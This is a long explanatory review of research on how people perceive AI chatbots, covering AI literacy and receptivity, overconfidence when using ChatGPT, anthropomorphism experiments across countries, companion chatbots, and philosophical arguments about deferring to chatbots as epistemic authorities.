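Tully and colleagues think knowledgeable people are less drawn to AI because it seems less magical to them. When AI tells a good joke, someone who doesn't know how it works may assume it has a sense of humour and be amazed. Someone who knows that a program can find patterns in thousands of jokes is less impressed. The researchers measured this sense of magic with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Among the 1,006 Americans, agreement correlated at −0.34 with AI literacy.

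They then used *mediation analysis*, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't:

total link = direct link + (a × b)

Here *a* is how much the sense of magic changes with each extra right answer on the test, and *b* is how much the preference for AI changes with each extra point of magic among people with the same test score. The value of *a* was −0.09. Overall, each extra right answer went with a preference for AI 0.10 points lower on a seven-point scale. To see how uncertain a × b was, the researchers resampled their participants 10,000 times and recalculated it each time. Nearly all results fell between −0.03 and −0.01.

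Seeing AI as magical accounts for roughly a tenth to a third of the link in that study. The study of 1,000 people added a second step, in which seeing AI as magical leads to awe and awe leads to receptivity. The estimate for this longer path was about as large as the whole link, which was itself very small.

The calculation can't distinguish causes from correlations. The *b* in the formula is a correlation between two opinions that the same person gave in the same sitting. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI for other reasons may also call it magical, and the product would still differ from zero. Agreeing with one of the statements, that seeing how AI works would be like watching "a magic show", is close to admitting that one doesn't know how it works, so that statement may overlap with the literacy test. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured literacy rather than changing it,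 so the studies can't show that teaching people about AI would make them less willing to use it.

One experiment, reported in the paper's appendix, tried to change how magical AI seemed. It had 1,032 Americans read a description of music written by AI, which emphasised wonder and enchantment for some and speed and reliability for others. They then rated how likely they would be to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. If magic explains why people with low AI literacy are keener to use AI, the link between literacy and keenness should be stronger after the magical description. The correlation was −0.12 in that group and −0.06 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The magical description didn't make people keener overall either. A paragraph may be too little to change how people feel about AI, but for now the evidence that magic explains the link is mainly correlational.

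### Tasks that reverse the link

In the last study, the researchers divided 1,006 members of a consumer panel into two groups and gave each group a different type of task. Members rated whether they would prefer a human or AI for each of ten tasks. The first group's tasks seemed to require distinctly human attributes, such as emotion or culture, and included writing an opinion piece for a news outlet and counselling people at the end of their lives. The second group's tasks came from the same fields but didn't seem to require those attributes, and included checking a news outlet's sources and analysing medical test results.

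Each extra right answer on the literacy test was associated with a preference for AI that was 0.12 points lower for the human tasks, as in the earlier studies, but 0.08 points higher for the other tasks. So people with higher literacy aren't against using AI in general.

The same numbers could also mean that knowledgeable people distinguish more sharply between tasks. Everyone except the very lowest scorers tended to prefer AI more for the second kind of task, but the gap grew with literacy, from about 0.6 points among people one standard deviation below average to about 1.7 among those one standard deviation above.

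The researchers attribute the reversal to a sense of magic, which the second kind of task shouldn't evoke. Perceived competence might also explain it. Someone who understands AI may think it is good at reading test results and bad at comforting the dying, and want to use it accordingly. The analyses of perceived capability averaged each person's ratings over many tasks, which could have hidden such differences between tasks.

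Careless answering is another possible explanation. People who click at random do badly on a literacy test, and their preferences average out near the middle of the scale. If attentive people prefer humans for the human tasks and AI for the others, careless people will seem keener on AI than attentive people for the human tasks and less keen for the others. The last study found this pattern. Random clicking would also exaggerate the use of tools that most people have never tried, and Inouzhe Valdes found the strongest link for those tools. The 1,006 Americans in the earlier study scored 13 out of 25 on average, while guessing alone would produce about 7.5.

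In most of their studies, Tully and colleagues screened out people who failed attention checks, although some of these checks were as simple as subtracting four from twelve. In the student study, 42% failed the check, and the link remained significant when they were excluded. Careless answers could therefore explain some of the effect but probably not all of it.

### Feeling knowledgeable and overestimating one's score

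Another well-known result seems to show that AI literacy makes people worse at judging their own performance. *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Computers in Human Behavior*) reports two experiments. In the first, 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once for each problem. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right but got 13.0. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.5.

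For the second experiment, the researchers recruited their own comparison group and offered a bonus for accurate estimates:

| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT improved people's scores by more than three points, but they overestimated themselves by about four points with or without it. This comparison therefore doesn't support the title of Aalto University's press statement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. ChatGPT users did overestimate themselves more than the people in the earlier study, but that comparison is weaker because those people took part at a different time and for a different experiment.

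The literacy finding from Fernandes and colleagues is based on self-ratings, not a test of AI knowledge. After the logic problems, participants in the ChatGPT groups rated themselves on 31 statements about their technical understanding, critical judgment and practical use of AI. Only self-rated technical understanding correlated with overestimation in both experiments, at 0.21 and 0.20, or about 4% of the variance. In the first experiment, people one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated their scores by about 0.8 problems more than the average participant did, but they didn't solve more problems.

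Someone who exaggerates their knowledge of AI may well exaggerate their score on a logic test too, without either belief affecting the other. The order of the questions also matters, because people who felt the session had gone well may have rated their AI skills more generously. Fernandes and colleagues list self-reported literacy as a limitation. Their experiments are evidence that people who *feel* they understand AI tend to be a little overconfident, but can't show whether people who actually understand it are overconfident.

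### Frequent users and informed users

Using a chatbot often and knowing how it works can go with opposite attitudes toward it. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average of 3.43 out of 5 for trust, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Students who said they understood how large language models work trusted it less, giving it an average of 3.06, compared with 3.35 for those who said they didn't or weren't sure. "I know not to trust it fully," one computer science student said in an interview.

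Based on the group sizes and standard deviations, the gap between frequent and infrequent users could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9 points, so it is probably real. The sample of 115 is too small to tell us much about the gap between those who claimed to understand the models and the others, which could be anywhere from about zero to 0.6 points. That gap was only just significant at the usual threshold in the paper's own test (p = 0.049), and it was one of many comparisons. If the true difference is 0.29 points, a study would need roughly 300 students to have a good chance of detecting it.

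Understanding was again self-reported. The students' fields of study are a better indicator of their technical knowledge, and computer science students trusted ChatGPT slightly more than the others did, but the difference was not significant. Bouyzourn and Birch point out that students may use ChatGPT often because they already trust it.

The caution among students who felt well informed doesn't appear everywhere. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026), a survey of 934 people, those who used AI more often trusted it more, as did those who rated their own AI literacy higher. After adjustment for age, education and other differences, the coefficient for literacy was 0.69, which can be read much like a correlation. That link is remarkably strong, but part of it may reflect some people's tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire.

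### Whether these measures agree

Literacy tests, self-rated knowledge and frequency of use measure different things. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies in which the same people took a test and rated themselves, with up to 2,765 participants in total. The average correlation between test scores and self-ratings was 0.055, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.16. Unreliable tests can't explain a figure that low, because two of the tests correlated at almost 0.6 with other objective tests. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, so other questionnaires might track test scores more closely.

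Self-ratings of AI knowledge were only weakly related to test scores among 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave them a self-rating questionnaire and a test, both designed to cover the same four areas. In the questionnaire, teachers rated statements such as whether they were skilled at using AI for daily tasks. In one test question, they chose which classroom task would suit a chatbot setting that makes its answers more varied. The correlations between the parts of the two measures ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers clearly overestimated their knowledge, while others underestimated it.

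Researchers often combine these measures under one name. The "AI literacy" scale in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) includes how skilfully people think they use AI, whether they always follow ethical principles, and how often they use products like ChatGPT. A daily user with a high opinion of their own skill could score well without knowing how a language model works.

The choice of measure can reverse a finding. In China, people who rated their own literacy higher had more trust, but Verí describes a test of 800 Israeli adults in which those who knew more about AI's effects on society and how to judge its output trusted generative AI less. Tests also seem to be better than self-ratings at identifying who can use these tools well. In a study of 83 people that Verí reviews, scores on a generative AI test predicted how well they did on tasks with AI help, but their ratings of their own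 ChatGPT skills didn't.

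## Perceived humanlikeness: who sees a person in the machine

A chatbot writes "I", apologises for its mistakes and asks how a user's job interview went. Some users feel they are talking to someone, while others see a program that produces text. Knowledge of AI may affect which reaction they have. Long before chatbots became fluent, psychologists were studying why people see human qualities in objects, and their explanations involve the person as much as the object.

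### Three reasons to see a person

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed three causes of anthropomorphism. One is *elicited agent knowledge*, which is what people know about humans and apply to other things when it comes easily to mind and seems to fit. Fluent conversation brings it to mind more readily than a calculator's display does. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever humans find hard, and this "human projection" looks like an example.

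*Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict what something will do. If Tom's boiler keeps cutting out for no reason he can find, he may start saying that it hates cold weather, because that gives him some explanation. *Sociality motivation* is the wish for company. Someone who can't get company from people may look for it in a pet or a program.

If the theory is right, Maria and Tom could disagree about how humanlike a chatbot is even after seeing the same conversation. Maria may want someone to talk to, which would make the chatbot seem more humanlike to her, or Tom may already have a mechanical explanation for its replies and not need a human one.

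### A questionnaire about fish, mountains and cars

Some people may also anthropomorphise more than others, whatever the object. In *Who Sees Human?*, Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) treated this as a stable trait and designed the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire to measure it. They reported that scores predict how much moral concern people have for a thing, how much responsibility and trust they place in it, and how much it influences them.

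The questionnaire has 15 questions, five each about animals, technology and nature. HRI Scale Database's *Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ)* (2025) lists them in full. Examples are "To what extent does the average fish have free will?" and "To what extent does a television set experience emotions?" The questions also cover intentions, consciousness and having a mind of one's own. People answer each question from 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much), so totals run from 0 to 150.

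Researchers usually report the questionnaire's reliability as *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how consistently people answer the questions and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.80 in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour* and 0.87 in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*. Both are respectable, but alpha rises with the number of questions. With 15 questions, an alpha of 0.80 requires an average correlation between questions of only about 0.2, and 0.87 requires about 0.3. Someone who thinks cheetahs have emotions may well not think the wind has intentions, and the questionnaire's designers separated animals from everything else. Alpha also doesn't measure whether a person would get the same score next year.

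None of the questions is about a chatbot. The closest are about "the average robot" and "the average computer", and what people imagine when they read "computer" has probably changed since 2010. A high score on the animal questions is also hard to interpret. Cows may really have intentions, so the score could reflect a reasonable view of cows rather than a tendency to see human traits in things that lack them.

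The questions are also abstract, so someone could rate every machine zero for consciousness and still thank a chatbot. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* contrasts these questions with an alternative questionnaire about everyday reactions, such as the feeling that a printer "is being deliberately awkward".

A general tendency to anthropomorphise doesn't always carry over to a particular object. In *Predictors of explicit and implicit anthropomorphism in house facades*, 305 people from Germany, Canada and Denmark answered a nine-question version of the questionnaire. Their scores had almost no relation to how much they anthropomorphised house fronts (the test statistic implies a correlation of about 0.05). The questionnaire may do better with chatbots, since they talk and houses don't. But it seems safer to ask people about the chatbot itself.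 David, Stowe and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *The 6-item specific object anthropomorphism scale*, where they designed a short questionnaire about one specific object.

### One chatbot in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how people see the chatbot itself. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries talked with GPT-4o in their own language for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 25% machinelike.

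The countries fell into two groups. In Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, the average rating was 3.98 on a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike). In the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, it was 3.29. The researchers identified these groups after seeing the results, which tends to make such a gap look more clear-cut than it is.

Language might explain part of the gap, because GPT-4o may have been more pleasant to talk to in some languages than in others. It can't explain all of it, since Nigerians and Americans both used English but fell into different groups. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. Countries that are culturally further from the United States tended to give higher ratings. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries it could easily be due to chance.

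The gap is also small compared with the disagreement within each group, where the standard deviation was about 1.2. The group of countries someone lives in accounts for only about 7% of the variance in ratings.

Humanlikeness ratings rose with age until roughly 48, based on the published coefficients, and then fell. On that curve, a 20-year-old would rate the chatbot about half a point lower than a 48-year-old, and a 70-year-old about a quarter of a point lower. Men and women gave similar ratings. So did people who had used AI a lot and those who had used it little, so practice alone doesn't seem to make a chatbot look more or less human.

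### What people noticed

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked people to describe anything specific that had made them feel they were, or weren't, talking to a human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their point of view, 23% how fast it replied and 18% whether it seemed authentic. Few mentioned the qualities that questionnaires usually cover, although most people agreed that the chatbot had them when the researchers asked:

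| | Rated the chatbot this way | Mentioned the quality unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathetic | 78% | 5.5% |
| Conscious | 75% | under 0.5% |

The researchers conclude that people see a chatbot as humanlike because of the way it writes and responds, not because they believe it is sentient. They suspect that questions about consciousness prompt people to agree with an idea they wouldn't otherwise have had. This is plausible, especially since most people in Colombatto and colleagues' survey rated ChatGPT very low on its capacity to feel.

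But the open question invited people to name something they had observed, and nobody can observe consciousness directly. Someone might notice that a conversation flows well, conclude that the chatbot is conscious, and mention only the flow. The table is therefore good evidence of which cues people notice, but weaker evidence of what they believe.

The percentages for unprompted mentions are rough. A language model sorted the answers using 38 labels, and when two researchers labelled 100 people's answers, they often disagreed. Their average agreement was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Rare labels pull that average down, and labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 32% and under 0.5%.

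### Making the same chatbot more humanlike

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people, 400 in each of six countries, to one of four versions of GPT-4o. The versions differed in presentation and sociability. The humanlike versions had a name such as Alex, a human emoji for a picture, an informal style, and replies that varied in speed and length. The sociable versions expressed warmth and empathy, asked personal follow-up questions, and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable ones were factual and focused on the task.

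The table shows how much each version raised the humanlikeness rating, on the same five-point scale, above the version with neither change.

| | Factual replies | Sociable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Machinelike presentation | 0 | 0.181 |
| Humanlike presentation | 0.204 | 0.386 |

The effects of the two changes were additive, and together they moved ratings by about a third of a standard deviation, or a little over half the gap between the two groups of countries in the first experiment. GPT-4o is sociable by default, and changing its instructions and appearance can have only a limited effect. Comparing very different chatbots might produce larger effects.

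Ratings rose on seven of the ten qualities the researchers asked about, but not on competence, intelligence or consciousness. People can therefore see a chatbot as more humanlike without also seeing it as more competent.

People also wrote more to the most humanlike version, but they didn't trust it more. The researchers measured trust with an investment game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. If Maria sends 40 points, the chatbot gets 120, and if it returns 60, she gains 20. The amounts people sent to the most and least humanlike versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

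The game measures whether participants trust the chatbot to be generous. Maria could believe everything a chatbot told her about boilers and still not send it money. The researchers had told participants that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, so anyone who took that seriously would send nothing, however human it seemed. But participants also rated how much they trusted the chatbot and whether they thought its information was correct, and the researchers found no overall increase in this stated trust either.

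### Whether the effect holds in every country

In the paper, the most humanlike version of the chatbot had a significant effect on the humanlikeness rating in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, according to which humanlike design reliably increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries".

The design may still have worked in those three countries. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so an effect of the average size would reach significance about 60% of the time. Even if the effect were identical everywhere, we would expect it to be significant in only three or four of the six countries. The results are therefore weak evidence that the effect varies between cultures, although the researchers also cite them in support of that. The experiment does establish an average effect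 across the six countries.

The same caution applies to the paper's most striking contrast, between Brazil and Japan. In Brazil, humanlike design increased people's self-reported trust in the chatbot, their desire to use it again and their likelihood of seeing it as a potential friend. In Japan, the version with a humanlike presentation but factual replies reduced all three. The researchers call these analyses exploratory. They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, 108 comparisons in all, about five of which would be significant by chance alone. Because of an upload problem, they never formally registered their analysis plan for this experiment, though they say they followed it.

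Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people in Japan, who are used to humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems fake. They also mention the common idea that Japanese traditions of attributing spirit to objects make people more open to humanlike AI. If culture can explain opposite results after the fact, testing that explanation requires a new experiment.

### Warm chatbots and competent ones

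The sociable version combined warmth with several other changes, so it can't show what warmth does alone. Kadambi and colleagues ran a better test, varying warmth and competence separately. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised perceived humanlikeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, whereas competence mainly affected trust.

Most of the change came from improving the least competent and least warm chatbots. Raising competence from minimal to medium added 2.0 points of trust, out of a total gain of 2.3. The same step in warmth added 1.0 of the 1.3 points of humanlikeness. Companies rarely release chatbots that are deliberately cold or incompetent, so the differences between real products probably matter less than these totals imply.

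Competence didn't raise humanlikeness, which is odd because it made the chatbot seem 0.9 points warmer. Judging by the effect of warmth, that increase alone should have added about 0.4 points of humanlikeness. Perhaps very competent answers also seem more machinelike, which would cancel the gain, but the experiment didn't test this.

Another 57 people talked with chatbots that varied in affective empathy (sharing someone's feelings) and cognitive empathy (understanding their point of view). Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more humanlike by 0.5 points and cognitive empathy by 0.4, but only cognitive empathy raised trust, by 0.5 points. Users who feel understood may expect more relevant answers, but sharing their feelings doesn't make a chatbot's answers more accurate.

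People who discussed relationships or healthy living also rated the chatbots as more humanlike (about 4 out of 7) than those who discussed biology or American history (about 3.3). This difference appeared in both halves of the experiment, while trust barely differed between topics. Two people may therefore disagree about how human a chatbot seems partly because they asked it about different things.

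These results conflict with Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' in one respect. Warmth raised trust a little here, but sociability had no overall effect on trust in their larger experiment. The difference may be due to study design, because each of Kadambi and colleagues' participants tried nine versions in a row, which makes a cold one stand out, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues gave each person only one.

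Kadambi and colleagues recruited participants from the University of Southern California and the surrounding area, with an average age under 21. The ten-country results suggest that people this young see chatbots as less humanlike than middle-aged people do. It is unknown whether they also react differently to warmth.

Hardly anyone in the ten-country study mentioned warmth when explaining what had seemed human, yet changing the chatbot's warmth in this experiment clearly affected how human it seemed. People may not know what shapes their impression, or they may describe a warm reply as one that flows well or shows understanding. In either case, asking users why a chatbot seems human is a poor substitute for changing its behavior and measuring the effect.

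### What people hear about AI

Perceived humanlikeness can change even when the chatbot doesn't. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three videos under five minutes long, which presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. Participants then rated the extent to which they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

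The companion video raised ratings of humanlikeness to 2.62 out of 7, compared with 2.15 for everyone else. It also raised ratings for thinking and emotion by about half a point each, but not for bodily capacities such as tiredness. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so although some people may have repeated what the video told them, that can't be the whole explanation.

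The companion video made models seem most human. People who watched it thought more highly of the models' capacity to think but trusted their output less than people who watched the tool video did. Trust averaged 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new people and again found that the companion video raised ratings of mental capacities. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Their answers matched Theta's 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But the machine video made people warier of answers that contradicted themselves. Its viewers agreed with these answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants.

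Theta gave many wrong or self-contradictory answers, and using it also weakened the companion video's effect on ratings of thinking, though not on ratings of emotion. A few minutes of use may therefore correct an inflated view of what a system can do more easily than a view of what it feels.

The metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected show how views of AI changed outside the laboratory. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human rose by 34%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer or search engine. Their metaphors also came to portray AI as warmer but slightly less competent. Among individual metaphors, humanlikeness had a weak positive correlation with warmth (0.17) and a very weak negative one with competence (−0.07), which fits the experiments.

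That rise may not have continued. Between Chen and colleagues' experiments in November 2024 and August 2025, ratings of models' capacity to think fell from 5.6 to 5.2 out of 7, and ratings of their emotional capacities stayed at about 2.1. But the two teams measured different things, so the trend in metaphors could have continued even though these ratings did not rise.

Cheng and colleagues found that women and non-binary people used more humanlike metaphors for AI than men did, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no difference between men and women in their ten-country study. Cheng and colleagues inferred humanlikeness from the wording of people's metaphors for AI in general, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people directly about a chatbot they had just used. The differences in metaphors may partly reflect differences in how people write. Older people and people of colour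 also used more humanlike metaphors, and the age difference roughly matches the ten-country results up to middle age.

Seeing AI as human doesn't always go with trusting it. Women and non-binary people described AI in more humanlike terms than men did, but their metaphors portrayed it as less warm and less competent, and they trusted it less. People of colour described it as more humanlike, warmer and more competent than white people did, and trusted it more. When Cheng and colleagues analysed all three qualities together, each was associated with trust, but humanlikeness less strongly than warmth or competence. The kind of person people have in mind also matters, since those who called AI a thief were thinking of a human but trusted it less.

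### Wanting company

Companion chatbots are well suited to testing whether people see a chatbot as humanlike because they want company. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Before learning their assignment, participants completed a standard loneliness questionnaire and answered three questions about whether they currently wanted company, support or someone to talk to.

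People who had a stronger desire for company tended to see Replika as more human later (a correlation of 0.40), and the link was about as strong on day 7 as on day 21. Loneliness had almost no correlation with how human Replika later seemed (0.03). People can be lonely without wanting company, for example because they have come to distrust others, so the result fits the theory's emphasis on motivation.

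People also anthropomorphised the word games, perhaps as if they were playing against an opponent, but how much they did so was almost unrelated to their desire for company (0.07). With 78 people in the chatbot group and 77 in the word-game group, the difference between 0.40 and 0.07 is probably real, so it is unlikely that people who want company simply give higher ratings to everything.

People who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. But how human it seemed had no significant relation to their scores on a separate questionnaire about their social lives, and overall the chatbot group scored no better or worse on it than the word-game group. People who saw the word games as more human also reported larger effects on their relationships, though the link was weaker. Word games seem unlikely to improve friendships, so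 some of the reported benefit may come from a habit of giving high ratings.

Guingrich and Graziano then looked at which of 29 characteristics measured on the first day best predicted humanlikeness. One model used 20 of them and explained 75% of the variance, but with only 78 people, a model that large will fit a lot of noise. A more cautious method, which tests predictions on people not used to build the model, kept six and explained about 35%. The desire for company was one of the six, with a very small weight. The other five were opinions about AI that participants held before the experiment, such as whether it can act on its own and whether it is good for them personally.

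## Perceived authority: when a chatbot's word replaces one's own judgment

*Perceived authority* means treating the fact that a chatbot said something as a reason to stop weighing the matter oneself. People can think a chatbot clever, friendly or almost human and still argue with it. Maria, who rated her chatbot's capability at 85, may compare its advice to buy a new boiler with her plumber's opinion, which means she doesn't treat it as an authority. Tom rated the chatbot at only 30, but he may simply do what it says if he would rate his own knowledge of boilers at 10.

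Perceived authority differs from perceived competence because it depends on what people think of their own judgment as well as what they think of the chatbot. A questionnaire about only the chatbot's ability can therefore miss perceived authority.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers call someone an *epistemic authority* when their superior position in some field gives others a special reason to believe them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, which has two main conditions. The authority must be much better placed to know, and the other person must correctly believe that the authority can and will help them find out. Perceived authority requires only the belief, even if it is false, so a chatbot can have it without being an epistemic authority.

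The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for *preemption*, the view that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons instead of being added to them. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) notes that the idea draws on Joseph Raz's work on political authority. A driver at a red light on an empty road stops because the light is red, without reconsidering whether stopping is worthwhile. Under preemption, a patient likewise believes a good doctor's diagnosis because the doctor made it, and gives their own guess no weight.

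The main argument for preemption is that if an authority is right more often than you are, you will do best by copying it every time, because mixing in your own opinion brings back your own mistakes.

On the rival *total evidence* view, an expert's word is strong evidence, but a layperson should still weigh it with their other evidence. Defenders of this view point out that experts can overlook something a layperson knows. Both sides agree that people should usually believe experts, but disagree about what to do when an expert's answer conflicts with something the layperson has good reason to believe.

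### A chatbot that is usually right

Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of yes-or-no questions about boilers correctly, Maria answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated (these numbers are invented). They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the chatbot will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. If Maria always copies the chatbot, she gets 90% right. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, she gets 80%. Weighing the evidence properly would also lead her to side with the chatbot every time, so here the two views lead to the same choice.

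Maria can do better than always copying the chatbot if she knows some things much better than others. Suppose the chatbot is right 90% of the time. Maria is right 98% of the time on a fifth of the questions, perhaps because she can look at the boiler, and 63% of the time on the rest, so her average is 70%. If she trusts herself on that fifth and the chatbot on everything else, she gets 91.6% right, which removes about a sixth of the errors she would make by always copying it.

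But she has to know which fifth it is. If she also relies on her own judgment for another fifth, where she is right only 63% of the time, her score falls to 86.2%, worse than if she had never used her own judgment. This risk is the best practical argument for preemption, because people often overrate themselves, as the participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments did.

The way chatbots fail counts against preemption. When a wrong answer looks just like a right one, Maria's own reasons may be her only way to notice the mistake, and preemption requires setting them aside. Those reasons may also be strongest on the questions a chatbot is most likely to get wrong. On questions that Kelly and colleagues wrote to make models answer incorrectly, people tended to do best on the kinds of task where the models did worst.

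Unpredictable failures also make it hard to say what the chatbot is an authority on. Zagzebski's view concerns authority within a field, but a chatbot's abilities may not match any ordinary field. Vafa and colleagues, for example, imagine a model that can do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. If Maria deferred to such a model on all of mathematics, she could get basic calculus wrong.

Lange proposes a compromise in which users defer by default but reconsider in four cases:

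- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, though in practice it looks more like preemption with exceptions, since users who find none of the four defer. For chatbots, the exception for unconsidered reasons could apply often. A plumber can look at Tom's boiler, but a chatbot usually has only what Tom typed. If he forgot to mention that he replaced the pump last month, he has a reason to reconsider its advice. The exception applies less often to general facts, such as how long boilers usually last.

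Lange also argues that AI makes the usual dangers of deference worse, partly because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that would warn users of a mistake. The claim about self-doubt is too sweeping for today's chatbots, because some models in Kelly and colleagues' tests did express doubt or offer alternatives when they failed, though not often enough for users to rely on it.

Few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities by Lange's standards, which require sustained accuracy in a field, continuing checks and some way for users to notice problems. Lange's closest examples are narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans. A general chatbot is a much weaker candidate because people ask it about many unrelated subjects.

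### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers think that no amount of accuracy would make a chatbot an authority. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out an argument for this that Rico Hauswald has discussed:

1. An epistemic authority knows or understands much more about a field than a novice does.
2. Knowing and understanding require beliefs or similar mental states.
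3. Language models have no such states.
4. Therefore, language models can't be epistemic authorities.

One possible reply is that language models do have beliefs. Hauswald considers this reply but doesn't adopt it, and its drawback is that it makes authority depend on an unsettled question about minds. Another possible reply is that understanding doesn't require beliefs, so anything that reliably explains and predicts events in a field understands it. Critics could fairly answer that this only changes what "understand" means.

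Hauswald instead drops the requirement that an authority must know or understand. He argues that users depend on language models much as novices depend on experts, so the definition of an authority should cover both. On his account, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of what is true, strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The signs are good if they are reliably related to the truth. Lange similarly argues that AI systems so plainly serve as authorities already that we should reject any definition that excludes them, but this will persuade only people who share that intuition.

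One of Mizrahi's two objections to treating language models as authorities is that they may be "bullshit machines", a term philosophers use for systems that produce text without regard for whether it is true. If they are, Mizrahi argues, their outputs can't be reliable signs of the truth. But an instrument can be reliable without any concern for truth, as a thermometer is. Testing can show whether a model is reliable enough on a given subject, and the answer changes as models improve.

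Mizrahi's other objection is that language models can't take responsibility for what they produce. Similarly, philosophers of science largely accept that trust, as opposed to mere reliance, is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, according to *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023). A defender of Hauswald could reply that accountability matters mainly because it makes experts careful, and that tests can establish reliability directly. This reply works better for someone who only wants to know a fact than for someone who may later need to hold a person responsible for bad advice.

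The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* argues that stretching concepts such as testimony to fit AI does little to settle the important questions. Testimony usually requires an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. The argument seems right about the practical question, since Maria still has to decide when to believe the chatbot, whether or not its output counts as testimony.

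In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that accuracy alone does not make an AI system an expert. They are responding to scholars who hold that very accurate systems deserve the status of experts and authorities, and that people therefore have a duty to rely on them. Ferrario and colleagues draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities and character. On such an account, a system could match an expert's answers without having the qualities that make someone an expert.

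One can accept this and still think that AI can have authority. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a different critic that the comparison with experts was meant to prove only that AI can be a source of authority, not that it is an expert. Even Ferrario, Facchini and Termine allow AI a weak kind of authority in certain contexts, according to *New Publication*, a notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. The main question left between the two sides is therefore whether accuracy alone can ever oblige a person to defer.

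### What makes a chatbot seem authoritative

Users rarely see a chatbot's track record, so they judge it by other signs. People usually need knowledge or effort to write exact figures, orderly steps and references to published work, and they often avoid firm wording when they are unsure, so readers have some reason to treat these features as signs of expertise. A chatbot can produce all of them whether or not its answer is right. A citation is especially persuasive because it suggests that the reader could check the claim, but it provides no support if the source doesn't exist or doesn't contain the claim.

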